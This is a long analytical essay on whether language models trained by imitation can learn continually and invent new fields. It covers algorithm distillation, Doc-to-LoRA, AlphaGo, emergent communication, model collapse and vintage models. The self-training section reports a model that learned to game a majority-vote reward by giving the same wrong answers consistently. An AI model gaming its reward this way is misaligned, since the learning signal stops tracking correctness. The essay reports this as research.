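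*Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that notes will still be very useful in practice, because newer models are getting better at using them and at finding information in long contexts. Some earlier models kept bringing up notes where they didn't belong. Kimi K2.5, for example, always mentioned a stored note about an apple, while Claude ignored it when it was irrelevant.

Byrnes would call this keeping track of information. To show the difference, he imagines Grog, an adult from 30,000 BC who is given a database of 1,000 modern textbooks and told to design a cheaper lidar, a sensor that measures distances with a laser. Grog looks up a safety limit for pulsed lasers but has no idea what a laser is. Because of pretraining, today's models rarely seem this lost, but Byrnes expects them to be as helpless as Grog in a field nobody has invented yet.

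### Imitators that aren't transformers

If the number of layers is the problem, it would also limit transformers trained in other ways. A commenter made this objection, and Byrnes largely accepts it. He believes reinforcement learning on checkable problems can't teach a frozen network to do large-scale continual learning either. So even if he is right about transformers, this part of his argument is not really about imitation.

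A recurrent network is less restricted. It carries a set of numbers, called its state, from each step to the next, so its chain of computation gets longer with every step. One commenter used AI to write a small program in which a recurrent network learned to imitate UCB, a standard method for choosing among slot machines that pay out at different rates. At each step $t$, UCB picks the machine with the highest value of

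$$\bar x_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar x_i$ is machine $i$'s average payout so far and $n_i$ is the number of times UCB has tried it. Suppose that after 25 tries, one machine has paid 0.6 on average over 20 tries and another 0.5 over 5. Their scores are about 1.17 and 1.63, so UCB picks the second machine, because it knows less about it. The commenter trained the network on runs of 50 steps and reported that it went on learning successfully up to step 100.

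This is an informal result about a very simple learner, but it shows that a system with frozen weights can pick up a learning rule by imitation and keep applying it for longer than any example in its training data. Scaling this up is difficult because UCB only has to store two numbers for each machine, while the deep Q network stores what it has learned in hundreds of thousands of weights. Byrnes grants that a recurrent network with a billion numbers in its state could in principle imitate a learner with a billion weights. He thinks that in practice training would never find this solution, and that running it would take an enormous amount of compute.

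Cole Wyeth's reply goes further by allowing the imitator's weights to change. Wyeth agrees that learning in the context window alone probably isn't enough. But an imitator could have a built-in update rule, and imitation training could teach it to use that rule the way people do. Its weights would then change as it worked on a new problem, much as a person's brain does. Wyeth concedes that engineers would first need a very good continual learning algorithm, but sees no reason in principle why imitation couldn't then turn it into something like human learning.

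As Byrnes restated the proposal, engineers write down a large family of learning algorithms that includes the human one, then use records of human behaviour to find out which of them people are running. Byrnes agreed that this could work in principle, and Wyeth accepted his description.

How hard would the search be? Byrnes mentions that even ambitious searches for new learning algorithms have covered only about 100 bits' worth of possibilities, or $2^{100}$ algorithms, which is tiny compared with the source code of a real one. For a family of that size, the theorem by Foster and colleagues gives an encouraging answer. With 10,000 demonstrations and a 1% chance of failure, the squared Hellinger distance between the imitator and the demonstrator is at most

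$$\frac{2\ln(2^{100}/0.01)}{10{,}000}\approx 0.015$$

on a scale from 0 to 2. But each demonstration would have to be a complete course of learning, such as a record of someone's career, and the guarantee applies only if human learning really is in the family. Nobody knows how to write down a family that small with human learning in it. Most of the work would go into designing the family, which is close to Byrnes's own view that people will have to reverse-engineer the brain's learning methods.

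In an earlier argument with Wyeth, Byrnes had proposed a test of their disagreement. AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself, would train from zero until its rating reached 2500, about the level of a grandmaster. A transformer would study the complete record of that improvement and, with frozen weights and no practice games, try to continue the trend to 3500. Success would be easy to tell from failure, because a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent can expect to score about 0.3% against them. Byrnes felt sure that the transformer would fail. Wyeth thought that a future imitator could succeed if it could simulate games and played about as many as AlphaZero does.

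Gwern Branwen sketched how a language model might do this for the board game Go. A position with an estimate for every point takes a few hundred tokens, so about 200 positions fit into a context window of 200,000 tokens. That is enough for 14 promising moves and 14 replies to each. The model could use these to improve its estimates for the original position, and further training on the improved estimates would then improve its next judgments. Byrnes had no particular objection to this scheme because it changes the weights, which he had argued is necessary.

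Wyeth has since become more optimistic about simple methods, saying that expecting learning without weight updates to fall short had led to worse predictions overall. Wyeth now leans towards betting that language models can learn continually if developers occasionally train them on their own reasoning.

### Programs trained on records of learning

Researchers have already run small versions of Byrnes's main thought experiment. In 2022, Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind introduced a method called algorithm distillation. They recorded reinforcement learning programs learning many small tasks, then trained a transformer to predict each next action from a stretch of the record that covered several attempts. In one task, Dark Room, the player moves around a 9 by 9 grid and gets a reward for reaching a goal it can't see. With its weights frozen, the transformer got better from one attempt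 to the next at finding goals that had not appeared in training. It also needed fewer attempts than the programs it had learned from.

The transformer can't have memorised where the new goals were, so it did learn something in its context window. But the grid has only 81 squares, so a player can do very well by searching until a square gives a reward and then going straight back to it. The same strategy works wherever the goal is. Finding the goal is closer to looking up a fact than to building new knowledge. Byrnes considers the paper misleading for similar reasons.

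Louis Kirsch and colleagues tried to make that kind of trick less useful in *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* (2023). They scrambled what the player saw and what each action did, so that the transformer couldn't rely on a fixed strategy. A commenter offered this paper to Byrnes as a counterexample, pointing to a graph in which the student scored higher than its teacher.

Byrnes asked whether the student had ever done better than the best play in its training data. Suppose you watch a friend take twenty tries to beat an opponent in a video game, mostly because it takes that long to find the opponent's weak point, and then you win on your second try. You have learned how to beat that opponent, but not how to work out the weak points of new ones. The teacher had probably kept improving after the part shown in the graph, and the student had probably learned from all of it.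 The commenter agreed that the graph was not evidence either way, but still thought the paper's tests on different tasks might be evidence.

OmniRL, a later system trained on randomly generated worlds, learns some simple tasks of a kind it has never seen, but it doesn't beat a good reinforcement learning program trained on the task itself. Another commenter cited a 2025 paper on algorithm distillation as evidence that a suitable design could learn this way over very long histories. Byrnes pointed out that in the paper's four main learning curves, the student never did better than the teacher had done within the context window.

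He also suggested cutting off the record before the teacher had finished improving, to see whether the student would continue to improve. Ilya Zisman and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2023. They made artificial records of learning by replacing most of a competent player's moves with random ones, then gradually reducing the randomness. When the records ended while many moves were still random, the student did up to twice as well as the best play it had seen.

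So a student can surpass everything its teacher showed. But here the good strategy was already in the data, and the student may only have learned to leave out the random moves, like the chess models that cancelled out their players' separate mistakes. It would be much stronger evidence if a transformer saw only the early stages of Breakout, before the tunnel, and later dug one. No experiment of this kind seems to have produced anything similar, and Byrnes suspects that researchers would have put such a result in their paper's title.

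He may be too quick to conclude that the approach can't work. These experiments used small networks and simple tasks, for which a few fixed tricks are easier to learn than a general method. A larger network might do better with records from thousands of varied tasks, but someone would first have to run thousands of learning programs to produce those records.

### Writing the context into the weights

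Some newer methods move information from the context window into the weights. In the basic technique, called context distillation, a model answers questions with a document in its context window, and developers then train a copy of the model to give the same answers without the document. This works, but it can take minutes for each document.

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a second network to produce the new weights directly. It doesn't replace all of them. To a weight matrix $W$ it adds the product of two much thinner matrices, a shortcut known as LoRA. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, the addition might take 16,000 numbers instead of a million. If $c$ is the document, $x$ a question, $y$ an answer, $\theta$ the original weights and $H(c)$ the addition, training makes

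$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta}(y\mid x,c)\;\|\;p_{\theta+H(c)}(y\mid x)\big)$$

as small as possible. This is the expected extra log loss from predicting the answers with the new weights and no document, when they actually come from the original model with the document in view.

Charakorn and colleagues compared Doc-to-LoRA with ordinary context distillation on 100 examples from a reading comprehension test. Context distillation with 100 practice questions took more than ten minutes per example and reached 65% of the score that the model gets when it has the document in its context. Doc-to-LoRA reached 87% in less than a tenth of a second. In another test, the network had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens, but it could store a four-digit number hidden in a text of up to about 40,000 tokens. The underlying language model can normally read only about 8,000.

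These results count against the broadest version of Byrnes's claim, that you have to run a learning process to find out where it leads. A network learned by imitation to skip hundreds of seconds of weight updates, and the result was better than running them. But those updates only stored one document in the model's memory, which is far simpler than learning from twenty years in a new career. When asked about the method, Byrnes said the ideas were cool but not what he meant by real continual learning.

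The formula also limits Doc-to-LoRA, because it trains the new weights to match what the same model does with the document in its context window. If the model can't use a linear algebra textbook correctly there, Doc-to-LoRA will copy its mistakes.

A more promising idea would be to repeat the process, writing the first chapter of the textbook into the weights and then having the changed model read the second. Its early layers might already encode what a matrix is, so it wouldn't have to start from the beginning on every pass. Charakorn and colleagues didn't try this. When a document is too long to handle at once, the original model reads each part separately and the program joins the resulting additions, so nothing the model learns from one part helps it understand the next.

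Developers already update some models frequently. Cursor, which makes coding tools, has used reinforcement learning to retrain its model on users' coding sessions as often as every five hours. But careless updates can damage a model's existing abilities, and someone or something must choose what is worth learning.

Byrnes accepts that a system that keeps retraining itself would be a real continual learner, but says the learning would come from the program that collects the data and updates the weights. He doubts that language models could get useful new concepts into their own weights this way without outside help. The dispute is partly about words, because a program that trains the model to predict its own best notes uses the same method as pretraining, with the model's earlier output instead of human writing as the text to imitate.

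### The test that nobody has run

When Byrnes described the linear-algebra test, he said that nobody had tried it, and nobody seems to have published a result since. The test would be expensive. Linear algebra appears all over physics, statistics, economics and computer graphics, so the developers would have to remove a great deal of text and pretrain a model from scratch. The model would have to be large, because a small one might fail simply because of its size. The test would also need a fair comparison, such as a group of people with the same textbooks and a few weeks to study them.

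Byrnes's evidence is indirect. He notes that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, and that models do worse in large codebases unlike anything on the internet. Both facts fit his theory, but they also fit the milder view that models can learn new concepts from context, only less efficiently than from training. His observations date from early 2026, and models have become much more capable since.

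In the closest published experiment, from 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested whether models could learn to translate Kalamang from a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. Kalamang has fewer than 200 speakers, in western New Guinea, and hardly appears online. The following year, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with all of these materials in its context window, translated about as well as a person who had learned from them.

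This result is weaker evidence against Byrnes's prediction than it first appears. Later in 2024, Seth Aycock and colleagues tested the book's translated examples and its grammar explanations separately, and found that almost all of the benefit came from the examples. The models they tested are now old, and current ones may make better use of explanations. Even so, Kalamang is an easier case than linear algebra would be, because it has nouns, verbs and sentences like the hundreds of other languages in the training data. A model mostly has to learn new words and rules for ideas it already has.

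## Whether invention needs feedback that imitation lacks

Even if developers could update a model's weights as often as they liked, something would have to decide which of the model's ideas to store there. Byrnes makes a separate argument about this choice, which would apply even to a model with a perfect memory.

### The sealed box

The argument starts with Byrnes's thought experiment, in which millions of language models are sealed in a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He thinks today's kind of model would produce no new sciences there, and he asks what engineers would have to add.

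Byrnes doesn't think notes in a context window would be enough, so the new knowledge would have to go into the weights. Some selection mechanism must keep the good ideas and drop the bad ones. If the only test is the models' own judgment, errors build up, because later ideas rest on earlier ones. So the mechanism has to test ideas by their results. Pretraining also matters less over time. If each century adds as much text as the original training data, human writing makes up less than 5% of the total after 20 centuries. By then nearly all of the models' knowledge has come through the selection mechanism, and Byrnes would no longer credit it to imitation.

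Suppose that one new idea in ten is good, and that the models accept 90% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 ideas they keep 90 good ones and 180 bad ones, so two thirds of their new textbook is wrong. If a theory depends on ten of these accepted ideas, the chance that all ten are right is about 1 in 59,000. If each idea had to pass three independent checks of the same quality, about 73 good ideas and 7 bad ones would remain, and the theory's chance would rise to about 39%. But if the models apply the same judgement three times, the same 180 bad ideas will pass each time.

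An idea needs a check that doesn't share the blind spots of whoever proposed it. Experiments can provide this check because their results don't depend on what the experimenter believes. A colleague who thinks differently can also help. Millions of copies of one model are much less useful for checking one another, and even different models make similar mistakes. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two language models both got a question wrong on one large set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

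The box also limits what anyone could discover in it. A simulated world contains only as much chemistry as its programmers put in, so human scientists couldn't find a new drug there either, though they could still do mathematics. A fair comparison would therefore be between the AI and people in the same box, as Levoso suggested.

### Judging ideas without a checker

People did mathematics for thousands of years before any program could check a proof. Byrnes makes this point himself in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, although it looks like an objection to his view. He says that some mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody has given them new data. He credits this to "discernment", a sense of whether ideas are plausible and fit together, which works in any subject and improves with practice. Evolution doesn't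 need it because it produces an enormous number of variations, but scientists need it to work out which experiments are worth doing.

If that is right, not every idea in the box needs an outside test. The argument has to be that the models' discernment is too poor or can't improve. In early 2025 Byrnes complained that language models' judgements didn't accumulate, though he doesn't claim that the models have no discernment. A person who realises that a belief makes no sense can drop it permanently, and the next edition of a textbook leaves out ideas that turned out to be wrong. He saw nothing similar in the models then available to the public.

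Mathematicians' discernment can improve even when nobody supplies the right answers. This must be partly because they get feedback from the work itself. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 in two ways and gets 408 and 418 knows that at least one answer is wrong. Someone who derives a contradiction from a definition likewise knows that the definition is faulty. A language model can run these checks too. Quintin Pope, a researcher whom Byrnes quotes, says that a system can teach itself wherever it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. For example, checking that 53 times 61 is 3,233 is far easier than finding the factors of 3,233. It's much less clear that anyone has this advantage in moral philosophy or military strategy.

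An imitator may also have absorbed human standards of judgement from its data. In 2024, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues showed neuroscientists pairs of summaries of research papers, one genuine and the other altered to give different results while remaining coherent. The neuroscientists picked the genuine one 63% of the time. Language models averaged 81%, with the researchers counting the version to which the model assigned the higher probability as its choice. Learning to predict text had therefore taught these models something about which findings to expect. But the findings came from an established field, and the test didn't measure how well the models would judge an idea that starts a new one.

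Another commenter argued that people also get feedback from surprise, which constantly leads them to correct their beliefs, and that this is neither imitation nor the pursuit of a goal. Byrnes agreed that beliefs improve this way, but answered that surprise isn't enough to decide what to do next. In a new field, someone has to choose which experiment to run or which line of thought to follow, and he counts thinking as a kind of action.

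He's right that the two are different, but they can work together. A clerk who sees a colleague misread a tablet learns that a sign is ambiguous. The clerk can then think of several replacements, predict which one the colleague will understand, and try it. Byrnes would call this consequentialism, because the clerk is trying to be understood. But a good imitator of clerks would have learned that aim along with the rest of their behavior. The sealed box is a serious problem for a model that can only reread its own text, but a much weaker objection to an imitator that can try things out and respond to the results as people would.

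### Learning from what happens

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, goes further than Byrnes and thinks imitation is the wrong place to start. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, he said that language models learn what a person did in a situation, but should learn what happens as a result of their own actions. In his view, a system without a goal has no right or wrong thing to say, and so nothing to check its knowledge against. Patel replied that predicting the next token and updating on the surprise sounds like such a check. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not how the world responds to it, and that the model never learns from that response.

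The distinction is less sharp than Sutton makes it. Much human text reports what happened, from weather records to experimental results, and a model that predicts such text well has learned something about the world. Luo's experiment is hard to explain otherwise. But Sutton is right that pretraining never shows a model the consequences of its own actions.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) distinguishes rewards based on an expert's opinion of an action from "grounded" rewards, which depend on the action's consequences. An expert who reads a cake recipe and approves of it provides the first kind, and someone who eats the cake and reports that it tasted good provides the second. If the expert's opinion is the reward, the system has no reason to prefer a better recipe that the expert doesn't appreciate.

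Silver and Sutton also argue from history that an AI system without contact with the world will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". A system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by referring to spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got from one way of thinking to the next by forming hypotheses, running experiments and changing their minds.

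Their distinction fits the history of writing well. Being understood by another official is a grounded reward, even though it depends on a person. Their historical argument is less convincing as a case against imitation, because a perfect imitator would copy the scientists who replaced those older ideas and, if it had a laboratory, would run the experiments too. The echo chamber comes from shutting a system off from the world after training, which developers don't have to do.

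Patel later argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that imitation can help a model learn from ground truth afterwards. He compared human data to fossil fuels, which aren't renewable but didn't lead civilisation to a dead end. One reason to agree is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that occur. In Byrnes's made-up example of the hard theorem, a network with random weights would never succeed, so it would learn nothing. After pretraining, when one attempt in a thousand works, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success.

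Sutton doesn't deny that a system could start from human knowledge, but he says that in practice doing so has always held researchers back in the end, because they get attached to it and lose to people whose methods learn from experience. Go is one of the best tests of this claim, because DeepMind built Go programs of both kinds.

### Go with and without human games

AlphaGo's training began with imitation. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a network to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from games people had played online. It predicted the move correctly 57% of the time. They then improved a copy of this network by reinforcement learning, with winning as the only reward. The copy won more than 80% of the games between the two. They trained another network to estimate who would win from a given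 position, using 30 million positions from the program's games against itself.

To choose a move, AlphaGo combined these networks in a search. It simulated many possible continuations, and at each point in a simulation it followed the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $P(s,a)$ is the probability that the imitation network assigns to move $a$ in position $s$, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried that move. $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of those tries, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus that makes the search start with moves people would probably play. The bonus shrinks each time the search tries the move, so the average result counts for more.

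In March 2016, AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators and helped the program win the game. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* reports that the program estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play that move. A program that just sampled its moves from a network that makes such estimates would play this one about once in 10,000 similar positions, and practically never at a low sampling temperature.

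The search could find the move because its probability, 1 in 10,000, wasn't zero. With $c=5$, an untried move with this probability gets a bonus of only 0.05 after 10,000 simulations, but after a million the bonus is 0.5, equivalent to a 25-percentage-point rise in the chance of winning. The search is then very likely to try the move. After enough tries, the move's score depends almost entirely on how well it turns out, however strange a person would find it.

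So the imitation network supplied the candidate and the search selected it. Before the match, Silver and colleagues had found that the network improved by reinforcement learning was the stronger player on its own, but AlphaGo as a whole did better when its search used the original imitation network to propose moves. They suggested that people consider a varied range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

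People can make such moves too. In the fourth game, Lee Sedol won with the help of his 78th move, which DeepMind also gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. He had presumably thought ahead, rejected the ordinary moves and found that this one worked. A network that predicts how often people play such a move has not necessarily learned to tell when it is right.

The next program, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started it from random play and had it play 4.9 million games against itself over three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. During training, it rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and it eventually preferred variations that nobody had known. It was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences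 that human beginners learn early.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict experts' moves. It remained better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting training.

AlphaGo Zero's network still learned by prediction, though. For each position, the search produced improved move probabilities $\pi$, and training adjusted the network's own probabilities $p$ and its forecast $v$ of the winner $z$ to reduce

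$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a.$$

(There is also a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large.) The second part is ordinary log loss with the search as the demonstrator. The network imitates a player slightly better than itself, the search uses the improved network to become better still, and the process repeats. Training by imitation can therefore lead to play far beyond human level, if the demonstrator keeps improving and something outside the network determines who won.

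The search also made AlphaGo Zero much stronger during games. After a longer training run, the program had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the move its network gave the highest probability. That gap implies the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the program with search.

People have since learned from these programs. In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues published a study of 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. Players made better moves after superhuman programs appeared, and more often tried moves that nobody had recorded before.

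Go supports Sutton, but it's an unusually favourable case. The rules always determine the winner, and AlphaGo Zero could finish about 19 games a second. A clerk in Uruk might have tested a new sign a few times a day, with unclear results. Silver and Sutton themselves say that programs of this kind never moved from simulated problems with precise rewards to the open-ended problems of the real world.

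### Signals that nobody demonstrated

DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go but no games to copy. Other researchers have tried something closer to the invention of writing by giving simulated agents a way to send signals and no examples of how to use it.

*Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, 2017) describes agents that moved around a flat simulated world with coloured landmarks. Each agent had a private goal, such as getting a particular agent to go to a particular landmark, but they all shared one reward. At every step, an agent could send a symbol from a fixed set. The symbols had no meaning at first, and sending one carried a small penalty.

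The agents came to use different symbols for different actions and landmarks and combined them, so that one message meant "go to, green". The researchers had also rewarded the agents for reusing popular symbols, which encouraged them to combine a few symbols rather than invent a separate one for every message. When the researchers took the symbols away, the agents used pointing and guiding instead.

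A commenter raised this result with Byrnes, who had said that a language model trained without any language would never start producing grammatical sentences. Byrnes replied that the experiment involves no imitation. He's right, and the agents created a simple code because it earned them a reward, which fits his view fairly well.

Later experiments replaced the symbols with drawing, which is closer to what happened in Mesopotamia. In 2021, Daniela Mihai and Jonathon Hare trained one network to draw a photograph using a few straight strokes and another to pick out that photograph from several others. The networks learned to communicate, but people often couldn't tell what the drawings showed. When the training also rewarded similarity between the drawing and the photograph, as measured by a vision network, people could recognise the drawings much more easily.

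In 2022, Shuwen Qiu and colleagues had two such agents take turns. The first added strokes to a sketch, and the second could either guess or ask for more. Quick answers earned a larger reward, so the sketches became simpler during training and looked less like the objects. Mesopotamian picture signs changed in a similar way over many centuries, as scribes simplified them into groups of wedges.

None of these systems is writing in the strict sense, because the agents had no spoken language to record and so had no use for a pun like the arrow that meant "life". The researchers also gave them a drawing surface, a partner looking at it, and a reward for being understood, whereas people in Uruk had to notice for themselves that marks on clay could communicate. The agents' behavior resembles the later work of agreeing on signs and simplifying them.

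In a similar experiment, Tom Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave language models small artificial languages with no internal structure and had pairs of models use the words to identify objects for each other. With use, the languages gained some structure, and passing them from one generation of models to the next made them easier to learn. But sometimes they became easier because the vocabulary had degenerated, with one word used for many things. People in such experiments also simplify languages as they pass them on, but the models' vocabularies could degenerate in ways that human ones don't. Words have to be useful as well as easy to copy, and only the communication game tests their usefulness.

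### Models that learn from their own output

The easiest way to test Byrnes's warning that errors will build up is to train models on text that earlier models wrote. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues did this in 2024 with a small language model of 125 million weights. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and so on. The text got steadily worse. One passage began with medieval architecture, and by the ninth generation it had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this model collapse.

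When models learn from the writing of earlier models, rare ideas disappear first, which is a problem for invention. Suppose that each model learns from a million documents written by its predecessor and reproduces their proportions exactly. An idea found in one of those documents has a 37% chance of being absent from the next million, and then no later model will write it. Its chance of surviving for 100 generations is about 2%. This happens even if the models make no mistakes, because each generation is a random sample of the one before.

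A selection mechanism makes an idea much more likely to last. If some test makes documents with the idea 10% more likely than others to be kept and copied, a single example has about an 18% chance of starting a line of copies that lasts indefinitely. If the test doubles the rate of copying, the chance is about 80%. So the test doesn't have to be very accurate, but it must favour good ideas consistently.

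Collapse is also avoidable without any selection. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data in every generation, the damage was much smaller. Later in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied what happens if each generation's output is added to all the earlier data instead of replacing it. In a simple statistical model, replacement makes the error after $n$ generations $n$ times as large as after the first. With accumulation, it is never more than

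$$1+\frac14+\frac19+\frac1{16}+\cdots=\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx1.64$$

times as large, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total. Small language models trained on children's stories behaved in the same way. With replacement their predictions of real stories got worse, and with accumulation they didn't.

So the models in the sealed box would not have to forget what people had taught them. But keeping the original library only prevents decline. To produce something new, as the box is supposed to, the models also need to identify the best of their own output. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues showed in 2024 that filtering generated data with even an imperfect verifier can prevent collapse.

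A model can sometimes improve with only itself as the verifier. In 2025, Yuxin Zuo and colleagues had a model answer each mathematics problem many times and rewarded it for giving its most common answer. They gave it no correct solutions, but its score on a hard contest more than doubled. The majority answer was right often enough to be a useful guide, as with the chess players whose mistakes cancelled out.

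This doesn't seem to last, however. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues (2025) used a similar reward and found that the model at first improved about as fast as one trained with the correct answers. With longer training, it learned to earn the reward by giving the same wrong answers consistently, and its performance collapsed. This is close to what Byrnes predicted for models that keep whatever seems right. He was too pessimistic about the early stages, since a model can improve somewhat using its own judgement, but inventing in a box sealed for thousands of years would require a process that keeps working.

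### Groups of language models

A few researchers have tested whether groups of language models build on one another's ideas as people do. In the simplest design, a game of telephone, Jérémy Perez and colleagues had each model in a chain read the previous model's text and then rephrase it, continue it or write something inspired by it. The texts drifted towards typical values of properties such as positivity and toxicity, and they drifted more strongly when the instructions left the models more freedom. The texts didn't have to be useful for anything, so nothing pushed them towards improvement.

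In a 2024 experiment by Eleni Nisioti and colleagues, the models got feedback from a game, Little Alchemy 2, in which players start with simple things such as water and earth and combine them to make hundreds of others. The game shows at once whether a combination works, and players can use the result in later ones. Groups in which the models changed partners over time discovered more than groups in which all the models shared everything. Groups of people have shown the same pattern in experiments, apparently because too much sharing makes everybody try similar things.

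Discoveries in the game do accumulate, since later ones depend on earlier ones. But the game's designers decided in advance what could be made, and most combinations follow associations that are common in human text, such as earth and water making mud. Knowing these associations is a great advantage in the game, but would help much less in a field that nobody has written about.

Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes added an explicit selection mechanism in the same year. Twelve copies of a model played a game in which one player could give resources to another, who received twice the amount. After each generation, the half with the most resources survived, and new players wrote their strategies after reading the survivors'. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over ten generations and ended up much richer, while groups of GPT-4o hardly improved. This difference shows that selection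 alone isn't enough, because the models also have to produce strategies worth selecting. These models were from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

Vallinder and Hughes set the scoring rule in this experiment. The officials at Uruk had no outsider to tell them what counted as a good sign, so they worked it out from what their jobs required. An experiment closer to the sealed box would let the models choose their own problems and tests, run for many more generations, and compare the models with people in the same position. Nobody seems to have published one.

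## Models trained only on old texts

Researchers can test whether a language model could have made a past discovery by training it only on text from before the discovery, giving it the evidence that people had at the time, and seeing whether it makes the discovery too. The AI researcher Owain Evans named such systems "vintage" models. Nobody can run this test on the invention of writing, because there is no earlier text to train a model on.

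Training a model only on old texts is meant to rule out memory as the source of its ideas. A current chatbot that explains how gravity resembles acceleration was trained on thousands of explanations of the same idea. If a model trained on nothing later than 1900 gives the explanation, it must have put it together from other material, because its training texts don't include one.

### Two versions of the test

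Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, described the best-known version of this test at the Indian Institute of Science in February 2026. According to the transcript, IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), he would train a system with a knowledge cutoff of 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. He would treat success as a sign of full artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system with all human cognitive abilities. He thought the systems of the time would fail and that one able to pass was still a few years away.

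Hassabis was answering a question on stage, and he didn't say how to keep later knowledge out of the training text or how complete the theory would have to be. His 1911 cutoff also makes the test easier than it sounds, because Einstein had the central idea of general relativity in 1907, when he realised that someone falling off a roof would feel no weight. He published a version of the idea that year and returned to it in 1911. A full library of physics up to 1911 would therefore include the theory's starting point, but a library of English books would leave out most of this work because Einstein wrote in German.

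A more detailed proposal, the Einstein Test, supplies many of the missing rules. Developers first submit their system's design and training methods. A committee of experts then picks a past breakthrough, without telling the developers in advance which one, and collects everything people knew before it. The testers make sure the system has no other source of knowledge. They also tell it what problem the scientists of the time faced, without hinting at which facts turned out to matter.

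The system may request experiments, and the testers give it the results of any that scientists of the period could have done. It therefore gets some of the feedback that the models in Byrnes's sealed box lack. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical theory, or better. This standard is clear enough for the equations of relativity, but would be hard to apply to evolution by natural selection, which Darwin explained in words. The designers leave several other decisions to future experts, including how long the system may take and how many breakthroughs it must reproduce.

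Even a perfect imitator of physicists could easily fail either test. Suppose there were 1,500 physicists in the world in 1907 (a rough guess). One of them had discovered general relativity by 1915. A perfect imitation of a physicist picked at random would have about a 1 in 1,500 chance of doing the same in eight years. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, the testers would need about 4,500 imitations, each working for eight years.

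### A model from 1930

The largest vintage model with published results is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*). It has 13 billion weights, and they trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that date because works published before then are out of copyright in the United States.

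They first measured how well talkie could predict later history by calculating its log loss, in bits per byte of text, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times*. The loss rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Even a small rise in loss means a large drop in probability. If the loss on a 100-byte description rises from 1.2 to 1.5 bits per byte, the probability the model assigns to it falls by a factor of $2^{30}$, or about a billion.

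The curve is good evidence that the cutoff mostly worked, but we can't infer much from it about whether talkie could invent anything. A description can have a high loss just because it contains an unfamiliar name.

The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie predicted a second world war was unlikely, since "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", though its answer also described "smouldering animosities" in Europe as a danger. Many people in 1930 would have written much the same, so this is a reasonable imitation of them, including their mistakes. But talkie also predicted that in 2026 steamships would connect London and New York in ten days, when the fastest liners of 1930 were already crossing the Atlantic in under five.

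That mistake probably comes from the nineteenth-century text in the training data. A person in 1930 had read some old books but lived among new ships. The model is more like a mixture of everyone who had written in English up to then, and the newest ideas are only a small part of it. This is a disadvantage for inventing, because inventors usually start from the newest ideas.

Levine and colleagues also tested whether vintage models could learn to program. Nobody had built a digital computer by 1930, and the programming language Python dates from 1991. The researchers gave models of several sizes a standard set of short Python exercises, with a few randomly chosen Python functions in the context window as examples. Each model had 100 attempts at each exercise and got credit if at least one was correct. This rule is generous, since a model that solves an exercise once in 500 attempts on average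 has an 18% chance of getting credit for it.

The vintage models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, which is full of code, but they slowly improved as they got larger. All their correct programs were very simple. They were either a single line long, such as one that adds two numbers, or small changes to one of the examples. For the best one, the prompt contained a program that encodes a message by replacing each letter with the one five places later in the alphabet, so that *a* becomes *f*. The model had to write the program that decodes it, and did so by copying the line and changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

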